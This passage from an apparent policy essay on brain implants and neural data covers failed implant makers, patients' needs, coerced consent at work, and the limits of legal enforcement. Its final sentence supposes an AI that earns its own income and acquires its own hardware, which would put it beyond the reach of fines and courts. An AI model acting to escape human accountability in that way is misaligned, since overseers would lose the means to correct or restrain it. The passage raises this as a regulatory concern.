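Other patients have lost the implant itself. In 2010 Rita Leggett, an Australian with severe epilepsy, joined a trial of a device that recorded her brain activity and warned her when a seizure was likely. She came to feel that she and the device were one. When its maker, NeuroVista, ran out of money, she was told to have it removed. She and her husband offered to remortgage their house to keep it, but she eventually gave it up and grieved for it. The device only gave her warnings, so someone who relied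 on an implanted AI to remember or plan might lose much more.

The right to delete one's data wouldn't have helped either group. People with a failing company's implant need things such as the decoder trained on their brain signals, the technical documents a new engineer would need, and permission to run another company's software on the implant. Girardi couldn't even export his own recordings without paying. Legislators could require makers to deposit their designs and software with an independent body, and to pay into a fund that would support users if the company failed. This would make implants more expensive, but otherwise the cost of a failure falls on patients, who can't easily refuse to pay it.

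Even good support wouldn't return someone to the life they had before. If they had let their own skills fade, they could change suppliers freely and still be unable to manage without AI.

### Consent under pressure

Nearly all these rules rely on consent, which protects people only if they can afford to refuse. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* warns that employers or insurers could eventually demand neural data. Suppose a delivery company offers drivers a bonus of £50 a week to wear a headset that detects drowsiness. At first, drivers can refuse and keep their existing pay. Once most drivers accept, the company could cut basic pay by £50 a week, and anyone who refused would earn less than before the scheme began.

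A law can stop employers from asking workers for brain data. In the United States, the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 already bars most employers from requesting workers' genetic information, even if a worker would agree. A similar law for brain data could make exceptions for dangers such as a pilot falling asleep, and limit the device to detecting that danger. UNESCO's advice on workplaces and the EU's ban on inferring emotions go partway toward such a law.

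Protecting people from competitors is harder. If an implant made lawyers faster, a self-employed lawyer without one would lose clients even though no employer had demanded that they get it. Governments could ban the implant for healthy people, but their own lawyers or soldiers might then fall behind those of another country. None of the laws described here deals with this problem, and legislators have had little reason to try, since no implant yet gives a healthy person such an advantage.

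These laws also rely on the threat of punishment for whoever controls the AI. A fine of 7 per cent of turnover is a serious threat to a company that needs European customers, and Emotiv would probably have trouble selling headsets in Chile if it defied the Supreme Court. An AI that could earn its own income, obtain its own hardware and do without human customers would have much less to lose.
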